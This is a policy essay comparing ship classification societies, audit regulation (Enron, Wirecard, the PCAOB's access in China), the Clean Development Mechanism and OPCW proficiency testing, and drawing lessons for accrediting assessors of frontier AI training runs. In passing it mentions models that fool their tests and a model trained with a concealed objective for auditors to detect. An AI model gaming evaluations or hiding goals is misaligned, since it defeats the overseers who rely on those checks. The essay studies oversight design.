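The judge found that RINA had not used the ship's documents to draw proper attention to the vents, or imposed an operating restriction because of the danger. The emergency manual lacked basic instructions on what to do when the ship leaned. The documents on board were only in Italian, which the Egyptian crew could not read. RINA argued that the captain's mistake was exceptional and unforeseeable, but the judge decided that RINA's omissions had caused it.

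RINA strongly disagrees and, according to inforMARE, replied that two technical inquiries and several other proceedings had attributed the disaster to the owner and the captain without finding RINA responsible. Moizo and Sansa (2026) reported in *Disastro traghetto Boccaccio, non risarcite 1.097 vittime* that RINA had still not paid as of late November.

If the judgment stands, an assessor's duty can include making sure that the people who run a ship know about an unusual danger, as well as deciding whether the ship meets the rules. AI assessors could easily adopt this duty. An assessor who learns that a developer's emergency stop halts the training run but leaves copies of the model running on other machines should record this in the attestation. The licence should require the developer to tell the engineers on the night shift.

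### Switching societies to avoid repairs

An owner who faces an expensive repair can look for a society that will not require it. For example, a surveyor might tell the owner of a 20-year-old cargo ship to replace 200 tonnes of steel within three months. The owner could then switch to another society whose surveyor accepts the old plates. The first society would lose a client for doing its job, and the ship would sail with the same steel. The Erika moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to RINA in 1998, the year before it sank, although a change of society does not by itself prove that an owner was avoiding repairs.

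The RO Code makes it harder for shipowners to avoid overdue surveys and repairs by changing classification society. When a ship changes society, the old society must give the new one the ship's history, including overdue surveys and repairs and any restrictions on how the ship may operate. The new society cannot issue certificates until the owner has completed all the overdue work to the old society's specification. Within a month of issuing them, it must tell the old society when and where the owner dealt with each item. If a ship changes society for safety reasons, the flag state must have a chance to say whether the ship needs a full inspection. Societies must also take special precautions with ships at least 15 years old.

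The rule has a gap because it blocks new certificates only when work is overdue. In the example, the owner has three months to replace the steel and could transfer the ship to a new society in the second month. That society should see the problem in the file, but the IMO's code would not oblige it to demand the same repair.

A rule for AI assessors should cover every unresolved finding, whether or not its deadline has passed. The notified-body rules already require a manufacturer to disclose earlier refusals. In shipping, the old assessor's demands also remain in force until someone meets them, which would be a useful rule for AI. If the new assessor thinks a demand is mistaken, the licensing body should settle the disagreement, because the new assessor has an incentive to please its client.

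Owners can also change flags, and flag states' inspection records differ widely. Between 2023 and 2025, Paris MoU inspectors detained ships flying Cameroon's flag in 44 of 138 inspections, but detained none in 299 inspections of Cayman Islands ships. Changing flags is mostly paperwork. An AI developer would find it harder to move 50,000 chips to another country, though it could rent chips there for its next training run.

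### Differences between ships and training runs

Ships are inspected often enough to measure how well their assessors perform. In 2025 the Tokyo MoU, the Asia-Pacific counterpart of the Paris MoU, carried out 35,546 inspections on 19,980 ships, according to *Tokyo MoU releases their PSC Annual Report for 2025*. If ten AI developers each applied for one licence a year, and someone inspected every application, there would be 30 inspections in three years, half the number the Paris MoU needs to rank one society. An AI accreditor would have to judge assessors by examining their work in detail, because it could not wait for enough inspections to compare them statistically.

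Many failures at sea are also visible. An inspector can see a rusted fire door, and an oil spill or a sinking brings investigators who can trace the cause back to a survey. By contrast, if someone copies a model's weights, the originals remain in place and the developer may never notice. A model that can fool its tests could pass every inspection. Ships can have hidden dangers too, such as the ferry's vents, but anyone who compared the vents with the drawings could have found the problem.

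The most important difference between shipping and AI is that ships travel. A cargo ship enters the ports of countries that did not choose its flag or classification society and have good reason to check both. A training run stays in a data centre, usually in the developer's home country, and no foreign inspector has a right to enter. Other countries could examine the finished model when the developer tried to sell it there, but that would be months after the risks of training had begun. A model that the developer used only internally would never reach them. An AI treaty that copied shipping's private assessors would therefore also have to give someone from outside the developer's home country the right to inspect the data centre during the run.

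## Financial auditors and the regulators who inspect them

American inspectors have gained a narrower right of entry in finance. They travel to China to examine the files of Chinese firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. Gaining this access took more than a decade of negotiation and a threat to expel about 200 companies from those exchanges. Governments have also spent more than twenty years trying to stop auditors from being lenient with the clients who pay them, and researchers have measured some of the results.

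### What an audit promises

Shareholders own a company, but managers run it and know far more about its finances. In his 2025 speech *Financial Statement Auditors*, George Botic, a board member of the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), traced the modern audit to the 19th-century limited liability company. Because investors could lose only what they had put in, thousands of strangers could invest in a railway, but they needed a way to check what its managers told them. After the crash of 1929, US law required listed companies to publish regular accounts and have independent accountants audit the annual ones.

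A committee of the company's board normally chooses the auditor, and the company pays the fee. The auditor gives reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning an error or fraud large enough to change an investor's decision. To set that threshold, many auditors start from about 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, so at a company that earns $200 million before tax they might tolerate errors adding up to $10 million. The auditor does not promise that the company is well run or worth its share price.

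Many people think an auditor should catch any fraud and warn of any collapse. The profession calls the difference between what people expect and what auditors do the "expectation gap". Some of the gap is a misunderstanding, because auditors undertake to look for large frauds, but they test samples, and a good forgery can defeat a competent audit. The rest arises because auditors sometimes do less than they promised, which better public education would not fix. An AI attestation would invite the same misunderstanding, since people would probably take "independently assessed" to mean "safe".

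### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an energy-trading company, reported rising profits in the late 1990s while hiding large debts in partnerships it treated as separate businesses. In 2000 it paid Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, about $25 million for its audit and about $27 million for consulting and other services. An investigation for Enron's board later found that Andersen had billed $5.7 million for advice on deals with some of these partnerships. Andersen's auditors had to judge accounts that their own firm had helped design.

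In February 2001 senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees might one day reach $100 million a year, and they kept it. One of Andersen's internal specialists had objected to Enron's accounting, and soon after the partners' discussion Andersen removed the specialist from Enron work, after the company complained. Enron went bankrupt that December, after lowering its previously reported profits by more than half a billion dollars.

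The consulting fees drew the most attention, but $25 million from the audit alone would also have given a firm a strong reason to keep the client happy. A ban on consulting stops auditors from reviewing their own firm's advice, but does not remove their worry about losing the audit.

Andersen's staff had destroyed large quantities of Enron documents, and in 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and almost all its staff. That left the "Big Four": Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. Since then, regulators have had good reason to avoid destroying another large firm, because companies would struggle to replace it. An accreditor with only four or five competent AI assessors would be in the same position, so it would need penalties milder than closing one down.

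### Wirecard and EY

Wirecard, a German payments company, collapsed in June 2020 after it admitted that €1.9 billion in cash, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably did not exist. Trustees supposedly held the money in accounts at Asian banks. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved its financial statements for about ten years.

An auditor normally checks a bank balance by writing to the bank and getting the reply directly. The Financial Times reported in 2020 that between 2016 and 2018 EY had failed to do this for up to €1 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold at a bank in Singapore. EY had relied on documents and screenshots from a trustee and Wirecard. When EY pressed for proof in 2020, two banks in the Philippines replied that the documents showing Wirecard's balances were false.

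Limits on consulting would not have prevented this. Like TÜV Rheinland at the breast implant maker PIP, the auditor had a simple way to check the client's claims against someone else's records and did not use it properly. An AI assessor should likewise get electricity bills directly from the supplier, because a developer willing to hide a training run could also forge a bill.

Germany's audit regulator fined EY €500,000 in 2023 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and other public-interest clients for two years. The fine was tiny for a firm of that size. The ban was a more useful penalty because it cost EY business without forcing its existing clients to find another auditor.

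### Consulting limits, audit committees and rotation

The US Congress responded to Enron with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act bars auditors from keeping a client's books, designing its financial computer systems, valuing its assets or running its internal audit, among other services. They may still sell tax advice if the client's audit committee approves. The European Union went further in 2014 by capping fees for permitted services at 70 per cent of the average audit fee over the previous three years. Under that cap, with an average audit fee of $25 million, Andersen could have earned at most $17.5 million from other work for Enron.

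The audit committee is a group of directors independent of the managers. Under the 2002 law, they choose the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work, so the finance chief cannot sack an auditor for asking awkward questions. This works partly because directors are supposed to protect the shareholders, who lose money when accounts are false. An AI developer's board could hire the assessor in the same way. But most of the people a dangerous model might harm would not be shareholders, so the board's approval would be a weak substitute for the licensing body's.

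Rotation is meant to keep auditors from growing too close to a client. In the United States the partner in charge of an audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay indefinitely. In 2011 the PCAOB considered requiring firms to rotate too, but it dropped the idea after strong opposition. In the EU a listed company must change firms after ten years, though member states may allow up to twenty if the company invites competing bids. Germany abolished that extension for listed companies after the Wirecard scandal.

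The evidence that rotation improves audits is weak. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021) used PCAOB data on American audit partners and found no decline in audit quality the longer a partner stayed with a client, and little sign that a new partner improved it. Italy required companies to change audit firms long before the rest of the EU did. *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?* (Cameran et al., 2015) found that Italian companies' reported earnings were of lower quality in the first three years after a change than in later years, presumably because the new auditors were still learning the business.

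These are averages, so they may not reveal the rare client, like PIP, whose assessor grows dangerously close to it. Still, an AI assessor who needed three years to understand a developer would have missed several generations of models. Changing the person in charge every few years and having someone else repeat parts of the work seems safer than regularly replacing the whole firm.

### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

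Sarbanes-Oxley also created the PCAOB, which largely ended the American profession's self-supervision. A firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the PCAOB, wherever the firm is based. The PCAOB inspects firms with more than 100 such clients every year and the others at least once every three years. It can fine firms, bar individuals and revoke registrations. In November 2026 it moved to strip 97 firms of their registration, its largest mass revocation (O'Bannon, 2026, *PCAOB Strips 97 Audit Firms of Registration*).

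Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits, many because they look risky, and examine parts of each file. The most serious finding about an individual audit is a "Part I.A deficiency", which means the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence to support it. For example, an auditor might have accepted a manager's estimate of the value of unsold goods without checking any sales records.

The estimate could still be right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) points out that only one of 312 reviewed audits led a company to correct its accounts. The centre represents audit firms, so it has an interest in making deficiencies sound harmless, but the distinction between a deficient audit and incorrect accounts is fair. If an AI assessor attested to a data centre's access controls without testing them, the controls might still work, but the attestation would be worthless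 as evidence. A licensing body would need to know both when controls fail and when assessors haven't tested them.

In 2025 inspectors examined parts of 780 audits at 143 firms. Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, gives these deficiency rates:

| Type of firm | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| US Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six US firms in global networks, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
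| Other US firms, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| Other US firms, inspected at least every three years | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US firms in global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other non-US firms | 76% | 58% |

Inspectors favour risky audits, so the rates probably overstate how often auditors fall short in general. They still differ widely between firms. Flook reports in Checkpoint News that the rates were 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent at PwC and 13 per cent at KPMG, but about a third at the next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton. The PCAOB can make this comparison because it inspects dozens of audits from each firm. An AI accreditor would have far fewer cases, but it could still use the same test of whether the evidence in the file supports the signature.

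Audit inspections depend on auditors not knowing in advance which audits will be inspected. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, partly because senior staff had obtained confidential lists of the audits that the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) planned to inspect. They had used the lists to review those audits and improve the files before the inspectors came. Anyone who checks the work of AI assessors should keep the selection secret and be careful about hiring staff who hope to work for an assessor later.

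### Political pressure on the regulator

The Big Four's sudden improvement may not be entirely real. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that their combined deficiency rate was 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Extending the trend from those years would have given 14 to 17 per cent in 2025, about twice the actual figure. EY's rate fell from 28 to 5 per cent in a year. If nothing had changed, a fall that large in samples of 64 audits would happen by chance about one time in 6,000.

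Better auditing or more lenient inspections could explain the change. Audit firms see a draft of each report and can ask the PCAOB's board to remove findings, then appeal to the SEC. The law keeps these discussions secret. The four reports were dated over nine weeks, whereas a year earlier all four had the same date, and the post suggests that firms may have got some findings removed, though this is acknowledged speculation. The rate at smaller American firms also fell sharply, so special treatment for the Big Four cannot be the whole explanation. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, has said the regulator is still working out what produced the results.

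The suspicion is reasonable because the PCAOB depends on the SEC, which appoints its board, approves its budget and, since a Supreme Court ruling in 2010, can dismiss board members at will. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. Canadian Accountant reports cuts of 9 per cent in the budget and about 5 per cent in staff. The PCAOB completed 37 enforcement actions in 2025, 27 per cent fewer than the year before, according to Cornerstone Research's *Executive Summary of Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity*.

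Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that Logothetis wants inspectors to use each firm's own assessment of which clients are risky. This could let inspectors look at more audits, but it would also give the firms some influence over which audits are inspected.

The PCAOB survives with most of its legal powers, but outsiders can no longer be sure what a low deficiency rate means. An AI accreditor could face the same pressure from a government if that country's leading developers found the accreditor's assessors too strict. If the accreditor published the number of findings it dropped after the draft, as METR did in its review of Claude Opus 4.6, outsiders could at least see signs of interference. Fixed terms and a budget that no single government could cut would help more.

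### Whether inspections improve audits

A falling deficiency rate is poor evidence that inspections work, because the inspectors produce the rate themselves. Researchers have looked for other evidence, and foreign audit firms offer a useful comparison because some governments allowed PCAOB inspections years before others did.

Botic's speech cites two of these studies. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?*, compared foreign auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors it could inspect warned more often that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. These differences had not existed before inspections began, and they also appeared in countries that already had a good domestic regulator. Shroff (2020), in *Real Effects of PCAOB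 International Inspections*, found that inspections made it easier for the foreign clients of inspected audit firms to raise money from outsiders.

In *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020) found that American share prices reacted more strongly to unexpected profits after regulators began inspecting auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the reported figures more.

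None of these studies could observe audit quality directly, and a warning about a client's future may reflect unnecessary caution rather than a better audit. But they use different measures and their results agree, which makes the case for inspecting assessors considerably stronger than the case for rotating them. Lamoreaux's result is the most useful for an AI licence because it suggests that a foreign inspector can help even where the national authority is competent, and that an assessor may work harder merely because someone could check its work.

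### American inspectors in China and Hong Kong

Chinese companies began listing in New York in large numbers in the 2000s, and firms in mainland China and Hong Kong audited most of them. The PCAOB inspects auditors in more than 50 jurisdictions, but the Chinese government would not give it full access. Chinese officials argued that foreign inspections would infringe the country's sovereignty and that audit files might contain state secrets. The negotiations lasted more than a decade (Rappler, 2023). During that time, American investors bought shares in companies whose auditors no American regulator could fully inspect.

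In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that employees had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company if a foreign government blocked inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. In December 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking its inspections. It listed 35 affected audit firms in mainland China and 28 in Hong Kong, and the SEC then identified more than 170 companies that used them, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Trading bans could have followed by early 2024.

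China signed an agreement with the PCAOB on audit inspections on 26 August 2022. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) sets out three conditions the agreement had to meet. The PCAOB alone would choose which firms and audits to inspect, without consulting the Chinese authorities. Its inspectors would see complete, unredacted files and keep what they needed. They could also interview anyone who had worked on the audits.

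The PCAOB then tested the agreement. More than 30 of its staff spent nine weeks in Hong Kong and examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. They chose audits of the kind China had previously denied them access to, including those of large state-owned companies. One firm disclosed new information on the first day, which led the inspectors to add another audit. They requested two large document transfers, and the Chinese authorities met both deadlines. In December the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking its inspections. Erica Williams, its chair at the time, said this was possible only because of the leverage Congress had created.

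In a PCAOB statement the following May, Williams announced that the first inspections had found serious deficiencies in all four audits reviewed at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. She added that first inspections in other countries had produced similar findings, so the results do not show that Chinese auditors were unusually poor, but they do show that serious deficiencies had gone unchecked. The two firms audited 40 per cent, by market share, of the US-listed companies with auditors in China and Hong Kong. Congress had meanwhile shortened the period before a trading ban from three years to two.

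By September 2025 the inspections were in their fourth year. Botic said that they had produced critical findings at every firm, and that the PCAOB had also punished Chinese and Hong Kong firms for breaking its rules. But he said that companies were changing where they looked for auditors. Most of the roughly 70 companies based in mainland China that had listed in the United States so far that year used auditors located elsewhere. Some may have had innocent reasons, but an auditor in another country still needs someone to do the work in China, and Botic said that the PCAOB would look closely at such audits.

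Logothetis visited mainland China for the first time in October 2026, watched an inspection in Shanghai and met senior officials in Beijing. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) links the trip to closer scrutiny in Washington of the agreement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side regards continued full access as the key to cooperation. The threat that produced the agreement remains, because the PCAOB can reverse its finding at any time if China obstructs its work.

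The dispute shows that one power can check private assessors in a rival's territory, even when their clients include the rival's state-owned companies. The three conditions would transfer easily to an AI treaty: inspectors should choose the cases, see the assessor's whole file and question the people who did the work. However, the PCAOB examines auditors and their files, usually after the audit is over, and does not search the companies. Its inspections are therefore a good precedent for checking an AI assessor's notes, but a much weaker one for entering a data centre during a training run.

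Companies with secrets could also avoid inspection by leaving American exchanges. Two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned Chinese companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would withdraw their shares from the New York Stock Exchange. They lost some American investors but stayed in business. An AI developer could do the same if the only penalty for refusing inspection were the loss of foreign customers, and it might train its most sensitive models for its own government. The penalty would have to affect the training itself, for example by cutting off advanced chips, and it would stop working once the developer could get good enough chips at home.

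Washington could withhold something that Chinese companies wanted. An international licence would also require foreign inspectors to read the files of assessors in California, and it is hard to see what threat another country could use to gain that access. The United States would probably have to accept such inspections voluntarily, in exchange for the same access to assessors in China.

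## Who would accredit the assessors

The PCAOB's inspectors check firms that already have permission to audit. An AI licensing scheme would also have to decide which firms may act as assessors. Most industries leave that decision to an accreditor, but no accreditor has yet shown that it can judge who is fit to assess a frontier training run.

### The usual chain

An assessor follows an international standard for its kind of work, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, which the standards organisations ISO and IEC publish jointly. A laboratory applies to its national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain or CNAS in China. The accreditor reads the laboratory's procedures, visits its premises and watches its staff do real work. If satisfied, it accredits the laboratory for a listed set of tests. It returns at least every two years and repeats the full examination at least every five years.

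The accreditor must itself meet a standard, ISO/IEC 17011. It may not sell consultancy or do the same work as the firms it accredits, and different staff must hear any appeal against its decisions. Accreditors from other countries visit every few years to check whether it follows these rules. Those that pass join a mutual recognition arrangement, in which each treats the others' accreditations as equivalent to its own. Two international associations, ILAC for laboratories and IAF for certifiers, ran these arrangements for decades and merged in 2026 to form Global Accreditation Cooperation.

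American and Chinese accreditors both take part in the arrangement, so a buyer in Chicago can trust a Shenzhen laboratory's report on a bicycle frame. But the arrangement binds only accreditors, so a regulator can still refuse a foreign report. Regulators often add their own checks where mistakes could kill people, as the EU does when it designates notified bodies.

### What the AI standard covers

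ISO/IEC 42006 seems the most relevant standard. BSI (2025), the UK's national standards body, described it as the first international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, and hoped it would prevent a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance services, and AI developers provided many of these themselves. BSI also sells such certification, so it gains from a standard that excludes weaker competitors, but its concern about independence is reasonable.

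A management system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company runs its AI work. The certifier checks it against another standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose the invented developer's policy requires a capability forecast before every large run, with a review by a second team and a director's signature. An auditor accredited under ISO/IEC 42006 could confirm that the forecast exists and that the right people reviewed and signed it. But a competent auditor could still miss that the forecast leaves out the sixth model. TÜV Rheinland's approval of the quality system at the breast implant maker PIP had a similar limit.

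ISO/IEC 17029, a general standard for bodies that check claims, fits a training licence better. It separates verification, which means checking whether a claim about the past is true, from validation, which means checking whether a claim about the future is plausible. An assessor would verify the previous model's test scores and validate the forecast for the new model. An accreditor could use this standard today to examine an AI assessor's procedures and impartiality. To examine the assessor's technical competence, the accreditor would also need a separate programme of detailed requirements, and nobody has written one for frontier training runs.

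A competence test for assessors would be hard to write. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, notes that building evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend is notoriously difficult. There is also little agreement about which risks matter most. An accreditor can watch an assessor run an evaluation, but cannot easily mark the assessor's answer right or wrong if experts disagree about what the evaluation measures.

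### American laws that require auditors

In the United States, legislators have started to require AI audits before anyone has settled who is qualified to do them. Illinois was the first state to do so, with Senate Bill 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which makes annual audits compulsory from 1 January 2028 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and, with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. An independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act and explain each deviation.

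The Senate's text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Experience of employing or contracting with such experts counts towards this. The bill's audit provisions do not specify who judges the auditor's competence, and they create no register or accreditor. In practice the developer decides whether its auditor is good enough, at least until the state's Attorney General objects. The developer faces penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, while the auditor has no accreditation that could be withdrawn for poor work.

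The audits must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants wrote the standards known by that name. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) introduces a column arguing that the law describes a profession that does not exist. That may be slightly unfair to METR and its competitors, which already test models and review risk reports. But Illinois wants an opinion on legal compliance and internal controls, and few organisations have experience of both kinds of work.

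To protect trade secrets and security, the Senate's text lets a developer restrict an auditor's note-taking and stop the auditor from copying or keeping documents. If a developer used these powers fully, the auditor's file might contain almost nothing, and a future accreditor could not check whether the audit was careful. A licensing scheme should require auditors to take notes, though it could have the notes kept in a locked room at the developer's premises.

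The Senate's text would also let a developer comply by following a designated federal law or guidance document instead, provided that it required independent audits at least as strict as Illinois's. This resembles mutual recognition between countries, except that Illinois would compare the audit rules rather than the auditors.

California has begun to build the missing institutions, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The coalition campaigns for such laws and testified on the California bills. By its account, Senate Bill 813 calls on the state's Government Operations Agency to convene working groups to set standards and procedures for "independent verification organisations". Assembly Bill 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering or carrying out an AI audit.

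A register is useful because the state can strike a bad auditor off it. But registration proves competence only if applicants must pass a demanding test, which depends largely on the standards the working groups produce. Virginia is at an earlier stage. House Bill 797 required a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a law, and the Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

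### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control: monitoring of the models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that the White House had announced no way to enforce it.

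The accord asks each company to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor would assess whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection work as intended. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, correctly objects that the accord does not define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would profit from stricter rules.

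Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the companies have since agreed to each hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. Under these dates, a company could hire its auditor a month before it finishes the standards that the auditor will apply. An accreditor would want to see those standards first, because it cannot judge a firm's competence for a task that nobody has specified.

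Trump also told reporters that these models are so complex that it is very hard for outsiders to get into them. If he is right, that is a reason to test outsiders before hiring them.

### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose two remedies. The organisations that already evaluate AI would set up an accreditation programme with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. Policymakers would also create an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit modelled on the PCAOB that could revoke an auditor's accreditation. The government would have the final say on the non-profit's standards.

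The specialities matter because frontier assessment requires several different skills. A firm excellent at attacking a data centre's defences may know nothing about capability forecasts. An accreditor could approve it for security claims only, much as EU governments designate a notified body for particular kinds of device.

An industry programme could start quickly, but existing evaluators would write the entry rules for their own market. They might make the rules so lax that they all qualify, or design them to keep newcomers out. Government approval of the standards would reduce this danger, although the PCAOB's recent history suggests that it would also bring political pressure. Brundage and colleagues also want AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good the audits are. These assessments could begin before any law passes and would give a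 future accreditor some evidence to use.

### The Clean Development Mechanism

A regulator modelled on the PCAOB would still belong to one country. The best precedent for an international body that accredits private assessors directly is the Clean Development Mechanism, which governments created under the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty. The developer of a wind farm in India, for example, could earn one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide the project kept out of the atmosphere, and sell the credits to buyers in richer countries. A ten-member UN board registered the projects and issued the credits.

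The board relied on private validators to check applications, and project developers chose and paid these validators. A validator had to decide whether a project was "additional", meaning that the developer would not have built it without income from credits. This resembles a capability forecast, since nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. For large projects, a different firm normally had to verify the emission cuts later, so that no validator checked the results of a project it had approved.

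A firm that wanted this work applied to the board. A team of experts read its procedures, visited its offices and watched it work on a real project. An accreditation panel then made a recommendation. If the board agreed, it accredited the firm for certain sectors, such as energy or waste, and the member governments confirmed the decision at their annual meeting. The board could make spot checks at any time. It had to offer a firm a hearing before suspending it, but the suspension took effect at once, pending the governments' final decision.

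The board used this power against some of the largest firms. In November 2008 it suspended DNV, whose group also runs the Norwegian classification society, after a spot check found faults in its internal audits and staff qualifications. In September 2009 it suspended the British arm of the inspection company SGS, which could not show that qualified staff had properly reviewed its projects. Both regained their accreditation within about three months. In March 2010 the board suspended the German firm TÜV SÜD and partly suspended South Korea's energy management agency.

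So an international body can discipline large assessors from powerful countries without driving them out of the market. But the suspensions came after years of approvals and mostly concerned the firms' procedures. They did not establish which projects should have failed.

Researchers who examined the projects themselves found deeper problems. Lambert Schneider of Germany's Öko-Institut studied 93 registered projects for the environmental group WWF in 2007 and judged that additionality was unlikely or at best questionable for about 40 per cent of registered projects. In 2016 Martin Cames and colleagues reported to the European Commission that 85 per cent of the projects they covered had a low likelihood of delivering real and correctly measured emissions cuts, and only 2 per cent a high likelihood. Raphael Calel and colleagues later compared Indian wind farms and concluded that at least 52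 per cent of the credits approved for them went to projects that developers would very probably have built anyway.

The validators deserve only part of the blame for those figures, which measure the whole system. Many weak projects satisfied the board's rules, which let a developer argue from its own financial projections that a wind farm would be unprofitable without credits. A stricter validator might have rejected more of these claims, but it would have lost clients. An AI licensing scheme could repeat the mistake if it accredited good assessors but gave them a criterion such as "adequate safeguards", which a developer can meet with a well-written argument.

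The rules also required a suspended validator whose faulty report had led the board to issue too many credits to buy and surrender as many credits as had been issued in excess. This remedy would not work for AI, since an assessor who wrongly approved a data centre cannot buy back a model stolen from it.

The Paris Agreement's crediting mechanism has replaced the Kyoto system but keeps its basic design. A Supervisory Body of 12 members accredits private validators, and project developers still choose and pay them. Governments have tightened the rules on additionality and added a formal appeal process, which they had negotiated for years without agreement under the old mechanism. They evidently thought the criteria needed fixing more than the use of private assessors did, but it is too early to know whether they were right.

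### How chemical weapons laboratories qualify

The Clean Development Mechanism's accreditors mostly examined how a firm worked. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the global ban on those weapons, also tests whether a laboratory gets the right answer. Its inspectors may collect soil, water or blood after a suspected attack, and a wrong test result could lead governments to accuse an innocent country.

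A laboratory that wants to analyse environmental samples for the OPCW needs ordinary accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025, and then has to pass a series of proficiency tests. The OPCW runs two tests a year. Each laboratory receives samples that contain small amounts of chemicals related to weapons, mixed with substances that make them hard to find. It has 15 days to report which chemicals are present and provide supporting data. It earns an A if it identifies all of them and a lower grade if it misses any. It fails if it reports a chemical that is not there.

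To become and remain "designated", a laboratory needs three As, or two As and a B, in its three most recent tests. If its results fall below that, the OPCW suspends it and sends it no real samples until its results recover. The same rule applies to every country, and laboratories in the United States, Russia and China have all qualified.

The OPCW also plans for error and bias after it designates a laboratory. It sends real samples to at least two designated laboratories, together with control samples whose contents it knows. These controls caused a dispute in 2018, after the poisoning of the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England. Russia's foreign minister claimed that a Swiss laboratory had found traces of a different chemical agent. The OPCW replied that the substance came from a control sample it had prepared itself. Anyone who plants false evidence to test an assessor should therefore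 lodge a sealed record of it in advance with people both sides trust.

### A test with planted flaws

An AI accreditor could copy the method with an invented licence application. The examiners would write a developer's full file and plant ten flaws in it. The compute plan might omit a rented cluster that appears in the electricity bills. Former contractors might still have access to the weights, a benchmark might contain a scoring error, and a forecast might leave out an inconvenient earlier model. The file would also include harmless details that look suspicious, so a firm could not pass by objecting to everything. Each firm would have four weeks to report.

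Suppose that finding all ten flaws earns an A and finding nine earns a B, and that the accreditor adopts the OPCW's rule. If a firm has the same chance *p* of finding each flaw, its chance of an A in one test is *a* = *p*¹⁰ and its chance of a B is *b* = 10*p*⁹(1 − *p*). Its chance of qualifying after three tests is *a*³ + 3*a*²*b*, which gives these results:

| Chance of finding each flaw | Chance of qualifying |
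|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 95% | 55% |
| 99% | 96% |

Because each test checks ten separate things, the rule separates excellent firms from mediocre ones after only three tests, and the accreditor need not wait for years of real assessments. The actual figures would be less clear-cut, since real flaws would vary in difficulty and a firm that missed one might be likely to miss similar ones. An accreditor that found the rule too harsh could plant fewer flaws or allow more misses.

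The test could include a model with a hidden fault. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but not see its weights or training data, failed. The experiment suggests that this kind of test can give clear results, but that some failures reflect limited access more than lack of skill. Candidates should therefore get the same access in the test as they would have in a real assessment.

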